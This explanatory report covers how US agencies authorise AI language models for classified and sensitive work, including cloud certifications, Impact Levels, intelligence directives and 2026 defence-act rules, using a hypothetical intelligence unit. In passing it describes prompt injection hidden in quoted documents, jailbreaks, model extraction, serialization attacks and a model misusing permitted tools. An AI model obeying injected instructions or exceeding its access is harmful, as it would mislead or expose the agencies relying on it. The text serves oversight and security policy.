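# Clearing AI models for classified and sensitive government work

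## What it means to clear an AI model

Governments decide in advance who may see sensitive information and which computers may hold it. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they also have to decide whether a particular model may work on that information and which tasks it may do. A model clearance, as the term is used here, is a decision that one named version of a model may do stated tasks on data up to a stated level of sensitivity. It is not an official category in the United States, where most published rules grade the cloud or data centre that runs a model, not the model itself. An official who has to approve a model therefore has to combine rules for people, companies and computer systems.

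Suppose an intelligence unit receives several dozen Secret reports every day and wants version 3 of a commercial model, Model A, to read them and write a two-page summary each morning. A cloud provider already runs a data centre with government approval for Secret data. The company that makes Model A has a government contract, and half the analysts use the model at home. None of this means that the model has been cleared to read the reports.

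### Information, people and systems

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classified information according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as personal data about staff, falls below all three. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines it as unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect.

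Classified information has compartments as well as levels. Each compartment is open only to people with a specific need to know its contents, so two officers with Top Secret clearances may have no right to read each other's files. A few senior officials can also create special access programmes, which set tighter rules for a class of information than its level alone requires. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access would not protect it.

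A person must meet three conditions to get access to classified information. An agency head or a delegate must find the person eligible, which is the purpose of vetting. The person must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, which means someone in government has determined that he or she requires the specific information for a lawful official task. A Secret clearance alone therefore doesn't give anyone access to a particular file.

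An AI assistant first causes trouble with the need-to-know requirement. The White House order defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information. By that definition, an analyst whose assistant could answer questions about another team's sources arguably has access to that information even if she never asks. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), a report for *Fortune*, quotes former CIA analyst Brian Raymond on what would happen if every analyst's assistant could draw on all of an agency's secrets: "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond now runs a company that sells part of the remedy, but the order's definition supports his point.

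The same order also applies to the summary the model produces. People who summarise classified material must carry its markings into the new document, list the sources, keep the longest declassification period among them, and record their own name or identifier with the decision. They need training for this at least every two years. The order places these duties on persons, so on a plain reading the analyst who releases Model A's summary is responsible for its markings, even if the model proposed them. Under the order, a collection of individually unclassified facts can also become classified if putting them together reveals something new. A summary of Secret reports could similarly need a higher classification than the reports themselves, since the unit wants the model largely to draw connections between them.

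Computer systems go through a separate procedure. Staff grade the system by the harm its loss would do, choose and install security controls, and have assessors check them. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. *Approval to operate*, an entry in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the resulting authorisation to operate (ATO) as a decision to run the system and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the nation. The authorising official signs it and, in NIST's definition, formally assumes responsibility for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk. An ATO is a judgement about tolerable risk for a given purpose, not a certification that the system is safe, and an official with a different mission could refuse one on the same evidence.

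The unit's system also belongs to a special legal class. NIST's *national security system* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers systems that agencies or their contractors use for intelligence, to command forces or in weapons, and any system protected at all times because its information is classified. Systems critical to military or intelligence missions also count, but routine payroll, finance and personnel applications do not qualify on that ground. Because the definition depends on how a system is used, Model A would fall outside it if it drafted leave policies on an ordinary office network. The same software is covered when it summarises Secret reports, and must then meet separate, stricter security rules.

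In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises how agencies handle classified information, applied the existing rules to AI. ISOO (2026) forbids staff to enter classified information or CUI into any AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment that isn't accredited for that information. This rules out using the version the analysts have at home for such information. The test covers only the system and its connections, so passing it doesn't show whether Model A does the job well.

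ISOO also sorts AI systems into types. Open systems take in outside data and may change as people use them, while the logic of closed systems stays fixed until a developer alters it. A one-way system reads from outside but keeps whatever the user enters within a set boundary. These types help show where data can flow, but they are a poor guide to how a model will behave. ISOO lists consistent output for identical input as one of the usual marks of a closed system. But a fixed language model can still word the same summary differently on two runs, or leave out a different report, because the software usually picks each word with some randomness.

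### Four things that people call "cleared"

When someone says that an AI tool is cleared for Secret, "cleared" may describe the host (the cloud or data centre), the product (the software through which people use the model), the supplier (the company that makes the model) or the model itself. The host, product and model often come from different companies. Anthropic's model Claude was among the few language models approved for the defence department's classified networks. German recounts that it got there through a 2024 deal between Anthropic, which supplied the model, and Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which operated the software platforms and the cloud.

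The later history of that arrangement shows that a cloud host can remain approved after the model's supplier loses approval. In May 2026 the Department of Defense (styled the Department of War since 2025) struck agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its networks for Secret and more restricted data. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* lists Amazon Web Services, the host, among the eight. Anthropic, the supplier, was not included, though it had been the first AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems. The defence secretary had since designated it a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The dispute was not about a breach of the cloud.

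The eight agreements were deals with companies for whole network environments, so they were not model clearances either. When they were announced, it was unclear when any models would become available in those environments. A product may also be approved only for certain kinds of data. GenAI.mil, the department's own chatbot platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified data, so analysts using Gemini there were not permitted to paste in Secret reports.

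For the unit's request, the four approvals divide up like this:

| Approval of | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The host | The data centre may hold Secret reports | Whether Model A can summarise them accurately |
| The product | These users may reach these documents through this software | Whether a new model inside the same software behaves as the old one did |
| The supplier | The government may deal with the company | Whether version 3 suits this task |
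| The model | Version 3 may summarise Secret reports | Whether some other data centre may hold them |

The last row matters as much as the first. Passing every test on one network does not authorise a model to run on another, and running it on an unapproved host is a security violation even if it summarises documents very well.

### What is inside the model, and what surrounds it

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) set during training that determine how it responds. A copy of the weights on another computer is the same model, but changing the weights produces a different version, even if the supplier keeps the name. A clearance therefore has to specify a version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), a policy on AI in national security, similarly requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially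 modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data, and it changes the model's weights. The unit might want to fine-tune Model A on ten years of its own reports so that the model learns the house style and the names of local politicians. But the model may retain pieces of those reports, and someone who shouldn't see them could draw them out with the right question. A model given too little data can't do its job. But Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much." Once a model has been trained on Secret reports, a careful official would treat its weights as Secret, which limits where the model can run and who can use it.

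A model can use the reports without being trained on them. For each answer, it reads a context, which contains its instructions, the user's question and any documents the software adds. Reading the context does not change the model's weights. In retrieval, the software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. German describes secure versions in which an analyst on Iraq can search only a library of Iraq documents, and the system wipes questions and answers at the end of the session. Such an assistant cannot reveal secret reports on China that appear neither in the library nor in the model's training. But this protection comes from the library's access rules and the deletion settings, and a mistake in either would undo it even if the weights had not changed.

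The software may give a model tools to search a database, run code or send a message. A model that takes actions through tools, instead of only answering questions, is an agent. Model A, as the unit first described it, is not an agent because it only summarizes the reports it is given. If somebody later lets it fetch reports from other offices and email the summary to a distribution list, an error that an analyst would have caught could reach forty inboxes before an analyst sees it.

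The useful unit for a decision is therefore the deployment, meaning the model together with its host, instructions, data sources, tools and users. Tests on the bare model provide some information about every deployment that uses it, but they cannot detect a misconfigured library or a tool with too many permissions.

### Who has a say in the United States

The authorising official signs, but several bodies write the rules or supply the evidence.

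- The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's buying and property agency, runs FedRAMP, the programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies' unclassified work.
- The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses clouds for the Department of Defense, which grades them by Impact Level according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold.
- The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings AI to its staff; one of its senior officials told Federal News Network that more models would come to GenAI.mil at all classification levels.
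- The Committee on National Security Systems issues binding security directives for those systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established it in June 2026 and made NIST's standards the minimum unless the committee provides otherwise.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) supplies the technical authority: its director is National Manager for national security systems and can issue emergency directives to the agencies that run them.
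- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and sits on the committee through their chief information officer.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates the models themselves, though it does not authorise agencies to use them.

Official policy has begun to treat the model as separate from the chips and cloud services it runs on. The White House memorandum on AI lists "AI models and systems" as their own layer of a technology stack. It gave the committee and the White House budget office until early September 2026 to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and gave the defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to submit standard test methods. It also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to bring in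 new ones from several vendors faster. Testing and fast adoption conflict because every new version makes some of the old test results doubtful, and repeating every test each time will keep a unit on an older model.

### The order of the decision

It makes sense to start with the checks that can rule out a deployment soonest. The host comes first, because a host without authority to hold Secret data cannot receive any reports, however good the model is. Defence networks also require the department's own approvals. The next check is on the supplier, and covers where the weights came from, who can alter them, and who could cut off the service. Tests of version 3, in conditions close to the real deployment, are worth paying for only after these checks are passed. The tests need to establish whether the model keeps information within its permitted bounds, whether its summaries are accurate enough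 to act on, and whether it might misuse the access it has.

The official can use that evidence to choose a tier, which is a grade of permitted use based on the sensitivity of the data, the actions the model can take and the harm an error could do. The decision also needs a renewal date and a list of changes that would suspend it sooner. For the unit, a sound approval would name version 3 of Model A, the data centre, the document library, the analysts and the morning summary. Version 4 and the email tool would each need a new decision.

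## Checking what the hosting cloud is authorised for

The intelligence unit that wants Model A to summarise its Secret reports should begin by asking for the authorisation letter for the cloud that would run it. The authorisation required depends on the data. For unclassified work, most agencies rely on FedRAMP. The Department of Defense adds its own Impact Levels, which go up to Secret, and the intelligence agencies authorise their systems under a separate directive. Under all three, assessors look mainly at who can reach the data, over which network, and how well the operator protects it, and knowing this helps an official identify what has not yet been assessed.

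### How a cloud service gets through FedRAMP

For years FedRAMP sorted cloud services into Low, Moderate and High baselines. Each baseline is a list of security controls, such as access rules, logging and staff training, which get more demanding as the possible harm from a breach rises. On the general federal scale, a breach is low-impact if it would have a limited adverse effect on an agency or individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

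Rules that took effect on 4 July 2026 changed FedRAMP's terminology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, matches the old levels to the new "certification classes", with Low now Class B, Moderate Class C and High Class D. Class A is new, and is for providers that plan to reach a higher class later. The programme also now issues a "certification" instead of an "authorization". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says this is because far too many people, inside and outside government, wrongly believed that a FedRAMP authorisation accepted the risk on behalf of every agency.

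The certification rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June lay out the procedure. For Classes B to D it runs roughly like this:

1. The provider lists its service on FedRAMP's public marketplace and chooses a target class.
2. It assembles a package that describes the service and explains how it meets each rule.
3. An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises examines the service. The assessment must be less than three months old when the provider applies, though an assessor can refresh one up to nine months old by reviewing what has changed.
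4. The provider checks the whole package again within the seven days before it applies. It must apply in its own name and answer for the package's accuracy, even where an outside firm wrote parts of it.
5. FedRAMP reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service.
6. Each agency that wants the service reads the package and makes its own decision about an ATO.

A provider with a sponsoring agency needs that agency's signed ATO before applying through the older Rev5 path, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls.

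Class A requires much less. A recent commercial security audit can replace most of the evidence, and a review by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor is optional. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, according to a FedRAMP notice (2026). A supplier that advertises itself only as "FedRAMP certified" may therefore have had a fairly light examination, so an official should ask which class it holds.

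The agency has to grade its own system, because the cloud's class doesn't do that for it, and decide which data and users to admit. Under the 2026 rules, FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal data is sensitive, so providers document where they use government-validated encryption and the agency must judge whether that is enough. Providers now also publish a list of known flaws that they have chosen to accept. That list is probably the most useful part of the package for somebody about to accept the risk.

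### Automated evidence under FedRAMP 20x

The General Services Administration announced a new version of the programme, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Providers under Rev5 described their security in long documents built on Word and Excel templates. Under 20x, they instead show that they meet Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes such as logging every change, restricting network traffic and managing user accounts automatically. Software tests these outcomes repeatedly and records the results in a machine-readable format.

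FedRAMP asks for more evidence at higher classes. Class B providers should have at least one automated test for each indicator, while Class C providers must have at least two and Class D providers at least four. Class C also calls for six months of past results, and Class D for 18 months. A new service without this history can still get its first certification if it has the tests in place and agrees to build that record.

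Automated tests improve on written security plans, which describe only what the provider intended when the plan was written. A test can detect that an administrator switched off logging last night. But it detects only problems that someone has thought to test for and can express as a check on settings. For example, a script can confirm that a service logs every question put to Model A, but somebody has to read the reports to find out whether Model A left an important one out of this morning's summary.

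The two versions will overlap. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

### The fast track for AI services

In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began moving some AI services to the front of the queue. The offer covered conversational AI for routine and repeated use by federal workers, and a service had to meet five criteria:

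- It has the management features large organisations expect, including single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access by role, and live usage figures.
- It keeps customers' data separate and protected, and anything a model learns from training on a customer's data stays with that customer unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five major agencies want it, or the federal council of chief information officers has recommended it.
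- Agencies can buy it through the government's standing purchasing schedule.
- The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

Only the second of the five criteria mentions models, and it concerns where information may travel. A chatbot could therefore meet all five even if many of its answers were false. Leaving out accuracy fits the purpose of the fast track, which GSA announced as a way to get AI tools to federal staff sooner. GSA's deputy administrator said the 20x process cut authorisation time from months to a few weeks.

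OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, with a plan to complete 20x at the Low level by early November 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had reached 20x Moderate, the level now called Class C. The authorisation covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, which lets an agency's own software send requests to OpenAI's models. Agencies can reuse the security evidence, but OpenAI said that use of the products is subject to each agency's policies and authorisation decisions.

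According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the government version of the API offers all the "flagship" GPT models that commercial customers can use, but not specialised models for images, speech and the life sciences. The authorisation therefore covers models as a group, and a new flagship can reach federal users without anyone having authorised that version by name. OpenAI warns that commercial releases may reach the government version later, or not at all.

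The same page shows how the product differs from the version most people know. Software must send its requests to a separate government address. Web search in ChatGPT uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones, so an answer about this week's events may be out of date. The desktop version includes a coding mode and automations, which are closer to an agent than to a chatbot. An official could reasonably approve the chat window and refuse the automations, even though both come under the same FedRAMP heading.

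### Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6

Defence units need more than FedRAMP authorisation. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four Impact Levels, based on how sensitive the data is and the harm that would follow if it were lost, exposed or altered.

| Level | Data | Separation from other customers | Usual connection | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
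| 2 | Public information and some low-sensitivity data that is not CUI | Any kind of cloud, including one open to the public | The internet | No limit on nationality |
| 4 | CUI | Strong virtual separation; customers may share hardware | NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network | US citizens, nationals or others who count in law as "US persons" |
| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | NIPRNet | As Level 4, with a deeper background check for those who can reach customer data |
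| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated equipment in a facility approved for classified work | SIPRNet, the department's Secret network | US citizens, with at least a Secret-level investigation |

In January 2025 DISA marked the separation rules for Level 5 as under review, so an official should check the current release before relying on that row.

Impact Levels build on FedRAMP, but DISA says it is inaccurate to describe one as a FedRAMP level. DISA accepts FedRAMP Moderate as it stands for Level 2. Level 4 normally takes Moderate plus the department's extra controls, while Levels 5 and 6 take High plus a longer list of controls. A FedRAMP High service must therefore meet further requirements before it can hold a Secret report.

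DISA first examines the cloud service and grants a provisional authorisation if it is secure enough to host the department's data at a given level. The authorising official of the unit that wants to use the service then weighs the risk to that unit's own information and signs an ATO. The provisional authorisation applies to one named service, not to the company that sells it. A finished application, such as a chat product, inherits the protections of the authorised cloud it runs on but still needs its own provisional authorisation, so installing it in a Level 6 data centre doesn't make it a Level 6 product.

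DoD Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025), the department's public catalogue, lists each cloud service's provider, name, Impact Level, type and status, but has no column for AI models.

The cloud provider and the unit divide the security work according to what the unit buys. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) describes three cases. If the unit rents bare computing power and installs Model A itself, the provider secures the hardware and the unit secures the operating system, the applications and the logins. If it rents a ready-made platform, the provider also secures the operating system. If it buys a finished application, the provider secures nearly everything and the unit sets the rules for use. None of the three makes anyone responsible for testing whether the model's answers are right.

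Rules about staff can also fail in practice. The news organisation ProPublica found that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to maintain government computer systems for nearly a decade. US-based "digital escorts" were supposed to supervise them. In September 2025 the department banned cloud vendors from using China-based personnel on its systems and required a record of maintenance by other foreign engineers. ProPublica later reported that the ban had become law. This is a reason for the unit to ask who services the machines, and from where, even when the letter is in order.

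The section of DISA's guide on spills fits language models badly. A spill is the movement of information onto a system not authorised to hold it, as when an analyst pastes a Secret report into a Level 5 chat tool. In a cloud, nobody can easily find and wipe every disk that received a copy. DISA therefore has units encrypt stored data with keys they control, so that they can destroy the key and leave the copies unreadable. Units must also deal with backups and with anything left unencrypted in a running machine's memory. These steps work for a pasted report, but if a model has been fine-tuned on the report, destroying the key won't remove whatever the model has kept in its weights. The safe course is to discard that version of the model.

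### What "IL7" means

Press releases now mention a further level, IL7. When the War Department announced its agreements with eight AI companies, it said they would deploy their products in "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments", but it didn't define IL7. Federal News Network described IL6 as covering data up to Secret and IL7 as supporting "highly restricted data", which isn't a classification level.

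DISA's January 2025 guide has no Level 7. Its levels stop at Secret. DISA tells units with more sensitive missions to follow other existing policies, and notes that the intelligence community offers approved clouds above Secret. Officials most likely use "IL7" as shorthand for environments above Secret, including Top Secret and compartmented networks. The official who promised more models for GenAI.mil used the term casually, telling Federal News Network that they would come "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7". No public definition specifies the data, separation or staffing that IL7 requires.

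An authorising official who is told that a cloud is "approved for IL7" should ask for the document behind the claim. It should name the highest classification allowed, any compartments, the network and the person who accepted the risk. Without those details, the official can't tell whether a particular Top Secret report may enter the system.

### How intelligence agencies authorise systems

The intelligence agencies work under Intelligence Community Directive 503. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the current text, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, in October 2024. It applies to all systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, whoever runs them, and to other systems that intelligence agencies operate and fund mostly from the national intelligence budget.

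The head of each agency names an authorising official, who must be a government employee. That official appoints a security assessor, and the same person can't do both jobs. The assessor examines the system's security and privacy controls. The official then approves the system, with or without conditions, or refuses it, and writes down the reasons and any limits. A deputy may sign only where a breach would do low or moderate harm.

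Approval applies to a particular system on a particular network. An assistant that an agency has approved on its unclassified network needs a new evaluation for the Secret network and another for Top Secret. Agencies should otherwise accept each other's assessments as far as they can without repeating the tests, but they should test any configuration differences in the new setting. Accepting another agency's assessment does not give anyone a right to that agency's data.

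Sharing assessments saves a lot of work, but it also spreads mistakes. ODNI observes in the directive that when one agency accepts a risk, all of them in effect accept it, because their systems connect. If the first agency to approve Model A tested only the host, the second and third could receive extensive evidence about the host and none about the model.

Directive 503 contains no test designed for AI, but it defines information technology broadly enough to include software. An assessor could therefore examine Model A in its own right, and the official could require that examination. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the index of these rules, also lists Directive 505 on artificial intelligence. A 503 approval alone doesn't show that anyone has applied Directive 505.

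### What host authorisations leave out

People often mistake a grade for the host for a verdict on the model, and announcements make that easy to do. Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs' *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA’s eJARVIS* reported an "Impact Level 5 Authority to Operate" (ATO) for an AI application that analyses energy and utility data at military bases. The grade shows that the Air Force accepted the risk of running that application with Level 5 data. It doesn't show that the Air Force found the AI reliable enough for sensitive work. Under DISA's rules, an ATO signed only by one military component's official doesn't extend to the rest of the department.

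The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*, which covers an earlier chatbot, tells users that the system has an ATO because it meets the required security controls and has active measures to protect CUI. It says they may use the chatbot for operational purposes because of that protection. This fairly describes the usual basis for an ATO, which doesn't include whether the chatbot gets facts such as dates right.

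The next table lists each regime's requirements for the model. Prompt injection, in the last column, is text hidden in a document or web page that a model wrongly treats as instructions.

| Regime | Version | Training data | Behaviour | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, including 20x | Certifies a service, which may offer many models | No review of what the supplier trained the model on | No test of the answers | No specific test, though the general duty to look for weaknesses could cover it |
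| 2025 AI fast track | Names a product | Covers only what a model learns from the customer's data | No criterion | No criterion |
| Impact Levels | Authorises a service | Bars the provider from using the department's data beyond its contract | No test of the answers | Penetration tests of the service, with no test specific to models |
| Directive 503 | Approves a system on each network | Counts supply chain risk as a security risk, with no rule for training data | At the assessor's discretion | At the assessor's discretion |

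Because of these gaps, a file can be complete by every published standard for hosts even if Model A has never summarised a test report, though an official can still ask for more.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST has been working on part of this gap. Its general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, underlies FedRAMP and the defence levels. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system by adding controls, dropping some and explaining how to apply the rest. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes planned overlays for five cases: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

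NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. It issued a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, the kind that sorts or forecasts. When NIST updated the project page in October 2026, it still listed no overlay documents besides the concept paper and that outline. The overlay the unit needs, for an assistant built on a language model, had not reached a public draft.

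Even when finished, the overlays will cover only some of the empty cells. NIST intends them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, including training data, model weights and configuration settings. Such controls would make it harder to steal or tamper with Model A's weights, and could give assessors a common way to record which version is running. They wouldn't establish how often the model gets a summary wrong when nobody has tampered with it.

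### One model in four places

Suppose the maker of Model A offers version 3 on a commercial cloud, a government cloud with a Class C certification, a Level 5 cloud and a Secret network not connected to the internet. The unit could try the same task on each.

On the commercial cloud, analysts could have the model summarise newspaper articles, but they couldn't give it controlled unclassified information (CUI) because the cloud isn't accredited for it. However, they would probably get the newest version first, with live web search and every tool the supplier sells.

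The government cloud comes with an outside security assessment, which an agency can use as a basis for its own ATO. Civilian staff might then use a model there to summarise internal memos that contain CUI, if their authorising official agrees. Some features will be missing or work differently. For example, OpenAI's government version uses stored web pages.

At Level 5, the unit could bring in sensitive defence data, on equipment that isn't shared with customers outside the federal government. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* limits the company's Level 5 authorisation to specific products, and requires customers to use a control package called Assured Workloads and a paid support plan. A unit that runs Model A on Google Cloud without Assured Workloads is outside the authorisation.

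Only the Secret network can accept the reports the unit started with. DISA expects a Level 6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, but on separate equipment run by cleared US citizens. This expectation does not cover the model. Someone has to transfer new model versions to the Secret network, so it may still be running version 2 when the commercial service has moved to version 4. The unit should ask for a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with that of the version testers examined. If the two match, the weights are the same, though the instructions, filters and document search around them may still differ.

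Moving a model to a more secure host doesn't fix the model's own weaknesses. If version 3 leaves out an important report on one morning in fifty, it will still do so in a better-guarded building. All four copies contain whatever the model memorised in training. Prompt injection also remains a risk, because Secret reports can quote emails, web pages and captured documents that an adversary wrote. With no route to the internet, a hidden instruction would have trouble sending secrets out of the building, but it could still make the model leave a name out of the summary.

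### The case for relying on host controls alone

There is a reasonable argument that none of this calls for a separate inspection of the model. Agencies approve search engines and spreadsheets without testing every result. A well-run host limits the damage from any software, including software nobody fully understands. If Model A can read only what its user may read, can't send anything out and produces only a draft that an analyst checks, its hidden flaws have few ways to do harm. Host controls such as a blocked network route also stay in place when version 4 of a model replaces version 3, whereas tests of version 3 lose some of their value. Testing also creates a risk that rarely appears in the file, since analysts who wait six months for an approved tool may paste their notes into an unapproved one.

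This argument holds for some work. If an office uses a model to tidy the grammar of public announcements, the model has no tools, and a person reads every line, an expensive evaluation would teach the office little. The host's authorisation and a sensible rule about what staff can paste in are probably enough.

The argument depends on the analyst's check at the end, and the unit's morning summary weakens that check. The summary is meant to save her from reading every report, so she can spot a clumsy sentence in the draft but can't tell if it leaves out a report she hasn't read. Host controls protect the reports from outsiders, but they don't stop a misleading summary from reaching authorised readers. They do even less once the model can act, because it can misuse permitted tools from inside the boundary. For this task the unit needs both the Level 6 authorisation and separate evidence about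 version 3.

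## How the United States approves models for defence networks

The Department of Defense has given its staff models from three companies for unclassified work and signed agreements to add more to its secret networks. Over the same period, Congress and the White House ordered rules for the models themselves. The most important of these, a department-wide framework for assessing models, isn't due until June 2027. An official deciding on Model A before then can use parts of the new rules but has no finished standard to apply.

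### Security rules in the 2026 defence act

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act, and the one for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 required the defence secretary to put a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI systems and models in place within 180 days, by mid-June 2026 (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, in ETO AGORA's online archive of AI laws, 2025).

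The policy has to cover attacks that the rules for cloud hosts barely mention. These include prompt injection, jailbreaks, in which a user uses prompts to get around a model's restrictions, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by asking it a great many questions. The policy also has to cover model serialization attacks, in which malicious code hidden in the file that stores the weights runs when someone loads it. Such an attack would matter to the intelligence unit even on a network with no internet connection, because someone has to carry the file for version 3 across to it. Comparing digital fingerprints wouldn't reveal the code if the file was already infected when the testers received it.

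Congress also asked for standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, and for a report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on how well the department's practices work. The report must cover AI software that staff use without authorisation. Congress didn't require the department to publish the report or the policy, so the lack of a public copy wouldn't show that the department had missed a deadline.

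Section 1513 requires the secretary to write a security framework and apply it, through procurement rules, to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework covers model weights, source code, training data and the software that testers use to evaluate a system. The requirements should rise with the harm that theft or tampering could do, and the strictest should give protection similar to that of a national security system. The maker of Model A might then have to guard the weights in its own data centre almost as carefully as the government guards a secret network. Such care is justified because a thief with a copy could search it for weaknesses at leisure and then use them against the unit.

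Congress required a progress report on this framework after 180 days but set no deadline for finishing it. It also told the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security gained.

### The assessment framework due in 2027

Section 1533 comes closest to creating a model clearance. It requires the defence secretary to set up a team, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses and guidelines for those it is considering. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how a model was developed, and time periods for validating it. Security requirements, including FedRAMP's, are only one of the framework's required elements, so a host's authorisation would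 become part of the evidence on a model instead of substituting for all of it.

The team must also set levels of assessment based on the risk of the final use, and create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses. For example, version 3 of Model A might need only a light check before drafting leave policies, but a much heavier one before summarising Secret reports. A model clearance is mostly a decision of this kind, about a specific model and a specific use.

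| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on AI applications in their areas |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework and the governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, after handing its duties to another part of the department |

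The secretary must brief the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but the law doesn't require a public announcement.

The requirement in the fourth row applies only to "major" systems, which excludes many. A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it is in operational use, and it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The unit has perhaps a dozen analysts. Congress left the department to decide whether to count their deployment of Model A as a separate system or as part of a shared platform that serves many units. A separate system would fall below the threshold, even though a bad summary could mislead a commander. A shared platform would come under the requirement, but the assessors would then be examining a general service and might never see a morning summary.

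### Rules for the intelligence agencies

Congress wrote separate provisions for the intelligence agencies. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (ETO AGORA, 2025) requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI it buys or builds, including its efficacy, safety and lawfulness. Agencies have to keep tracking a system while people use it, so a test before launch wouldn't satisfy this duty.

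The same section requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to identify, by December 2026, AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change. Each agency must then adopt a policy for sharing the systems' components, including model weights, as far as the protection of sources and methods allows. A general model is easy to share this way, but one that an agency has fine-tuned on its own reports is a poor candidate.

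*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, covers almost exactly the unit's situation, in which a publicly available model runs in a classified environment. The Director of National Intelligence must ensure that the intelligence community's AI policies apply to such models "to the greatest extent possible". An agency therefore can't treat a commercial model as exempt just because somebody else built it. The phrase still leaves room for argument, for example when a supplier refuses to disclose the model's training data.

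The community's chief AI officer, or another officer the director chooses, must also set standards for testing models in proportion to risk, and for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before they buy them. The secure environment would help the unit a lot, because the unit could run version 3 on real Secret reports before committing any money. It can't do that on the supplier's website. The benchmarks for common uses may help less, because Congress's three examples are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, and a model can translate a report perfectly and still leave it out of a summary. The list is open, so the officer could add summarising. Congress set no deadline for any of these standards.

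### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, applies to both defence and intelligence. Under the heading "assurance", it directs agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms.

| Property | Definition in the memorandum | What it could mean for Model A |
|---|---|---|
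| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | On an ordinary morning the summary covers every important report |
| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It still does so when a report arrives in a new format or quotes an email with hidden instructions |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives | Told to put one border region first, the model does so every day |
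| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct them | Staff can see which reports the model read, recall a bad summary and switch the model off |

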